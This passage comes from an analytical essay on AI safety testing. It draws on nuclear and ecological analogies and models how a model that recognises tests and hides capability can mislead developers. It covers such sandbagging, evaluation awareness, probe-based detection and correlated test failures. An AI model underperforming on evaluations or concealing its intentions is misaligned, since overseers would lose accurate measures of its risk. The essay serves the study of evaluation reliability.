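Society also adapts, and the nuclear industry shows that this can work. After fuel plants replaced their vessels, a careless worker was much less likely to cause an accident, even though the physics of uranium hadn't changed. If the unrecoverable threshold depends partly on how quickly people notice trouble and act, faster detection and response would raise it.

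There is much less evidence for AI. METR credits OpenAI with extensively monitoring its own use of Sol, which uncovered several incidents. OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the July attack before its own inquiry had finished. These are real defences, but nobody has measured how far they move the threshold. Defences can also weaken in comfortable conditions, as the microbes' tolerance did. In Park and colleagues' model of lost skills, people gradually become unable to manage without AI because it works well.

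### An error that grows with capability

A safety buffer allows for some error in a test. Whether it is large enough depends on the type of error as well as its size. Let $C$ be a model's real capability, $h(C)$ the amount by which the test understates it, and $\varepsilon$ a random error. The test result is

$$M = C - h(C) + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100, the developer acts at a result of 80, and the random error has a standard deviation of 5. If $h$ is zero, a model at 100 has about a one in 30,000 chance of scoring below 80. The 20-point buffer is also large enough for a test that always reads 5 points low, since the developer would then act at a real capability of 85.

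Now suppose that models with a capability above 60 recognise tests and hide 60% of whatever they can do beyond that level.

| Real capability | Result if the test always reads 5 low | Result if models hide 60% of capability above 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 60 |
| 80 | 75 | 68 |
| 100 | 95 | 76 |
| 120 | 115 | 84 |

The model now averages 76 on the test when it reaches the danger point at 100, and the alert doesn't go off until its real capability reaches 110. More testing makes the problem worse, because a single test at 100 still has a 21% chance of exceeding 80 by luck. If the developer averages 25 tests, the random error shrinks to 1 and the chance falls to about one in 30,000, so the developer becomes very confident in the wrong conclusion that the model is below the danger point.

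An alert at 70 would have worked in this example, because it would have gone off at a real capability of 85. But to choose 70, the developer would have to know how $h$ grows. Nuclear analysts have benchmark experiments for this, whereas an AI developer would need models whose real capability it already knew, including some that were hiding it. If models hid all of their capability above 60, the average result would stay at 60, and an alert set any higher would not reliably go off.

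Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness grows predictably with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it does, based on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, but excluded the Qwen models, which didn't follow the pattern. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no simple rise that held in every model family. Nayan and colleagues found a weak rise, with a tenfold increase in size improving a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use by about 7 percentage points. Training a model to follow instructions added between 5 and 17 points.

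So size alone is a poor guide to how large the error will be. The error could still change between models, because developers change their training methods with every model, and the Apollo and OpenAI result suggests that awareness can rise tenfold within one training run. A fixed buffer is hard to justify because these studies show that some models could tell when to hide their abilities, although none shows that models hide a growing share of them.

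### Counting compute and reading the inside

One reply is to measure something a model can't change by recognising a test, such as the computing power a developer uses to train it. The developer knows that amount before training starts, when it can still decide not to build the model.

Compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability each year. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a fixed limit on compute allows nine times as much effective compute after two years. A limit on the mass of uranium would fail in the same way if each kilogram became more reactive every year. Models can't respond to a compute limit, but developers can, for example by training just below it and spending more on improvements afterwards. Compute is therefore a reasonable first filter, which is how Koessler and colleagues would use it. Developers can also set isolation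 as a condition for themselves, but they may wrongly believe they have met it, as OpenAI did with its agents in July.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues did this in six models using a *probe*, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a score. In the most informative layer of each model, the probe ranked a test prompt and an ordinary one correctly more than 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the probe's score barely predicted which replies did show it. The correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a randomly chosen formula did at least as well.

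The probe had still picked up something that affects behaviour, since pushing a model's internal activity in the direction it found generally made the model mention tests more often. Nayan and colleagues found that such internal signals can persist through rewording that confuses the model's own answers. But the available controls are crude. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker in test-like situations, and changed its behaviour more reliably by editing its instructions than by altering its internal activity.

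These methods are better at showing that a test overstated a model's safety than at confirming that a test was accurate. If a model behaves worse once researchers suppress its evaluation awareness, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did, the original result probably overstated its safety. If its behaviour doesn't change, the model may be safe or the suppression may have failed. An internal signal could also stop being useful if developers trained models to remove it. METR praises OpenAI for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning, because a model penalised in this way might learn to conceal its intentions.

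### Several instruments with one weakness

Using several tests should help, just as a fuel plant is safer when an accident requires two unlikely failures, but it helps much less if a model can recognise all the tests. If three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three miss it one time in 1,000. If the model recognises all three as tests in 5% of cases and does well on purpose, all three miss it at least 5% of the time, which is at least fifty times as often.

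The instruments therefore need to fail for different reasons. Three sets of questions probably share a weakness, but a set of questions, a record of training compute and a log of what the model did in ordinary use probably don't. Nayan and colleagues compared several ways of measuring evaluation awareness and found that only one of 15 correlations between them was significant. This is encouraging if you want instruments that don't share errors, but it also suggests that they measure different things, in which case nobody knows which to believe when they disagree. METR had this problem when it scored a single test of Sol in three ways.

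### Defenders who have to keep up

The remaining reply is that adaptation also helps people. If companies and governments learn from each system, the threshold may move further away as AI approaches it, and an estimate based on today's defences will be too pessimistic. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* (Chaparro-Pedraza, 2021) gives some idea of when this works. In one of its models, a population collapses when environmental stress passes 1.95 if it can't evolve, and 2.2 if it can.

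Between those two levels, the outcome depends on how fast the stress builds up. In her simulations with a final stress of 2, the population survived when the stress built up over 100 days but collapsed when it built up over 50. It was able to adapt in both cases, but not fast enough in the second. More variation among individuals let it adapt sooner and survive faster change. A population that couldn't evolve would have collapsed at either speed.

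How far evolution moves the tipping point also depends on how much adapting harms the individual. In the model, individuals that tolerate more stress die younger. When Chaparro-Pedraza made this penalty a tenth as large, evolution moved the tipping point from 1.95 to 5.19, compared with 2.2 under the original penalty. By analogy, cheap defences that many organisations can adopt might help far more than a few expensive ones. The analogy omits attackers, who also learn and may have the same AI models as the defenders.

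If society resembles Chaparro-Pedraza's population at all, the pace of AI progress matters as well as the level it reaches, and limiting that pace could help even if nobody knows where the threshold is. Defenders also need to know what they are adapting to, and a test that a model has learned to pass gives them little reason to prepare. Slowing down also has limits, since the original population died out above a stress of 2.2 no matter how gradually the stress increased.
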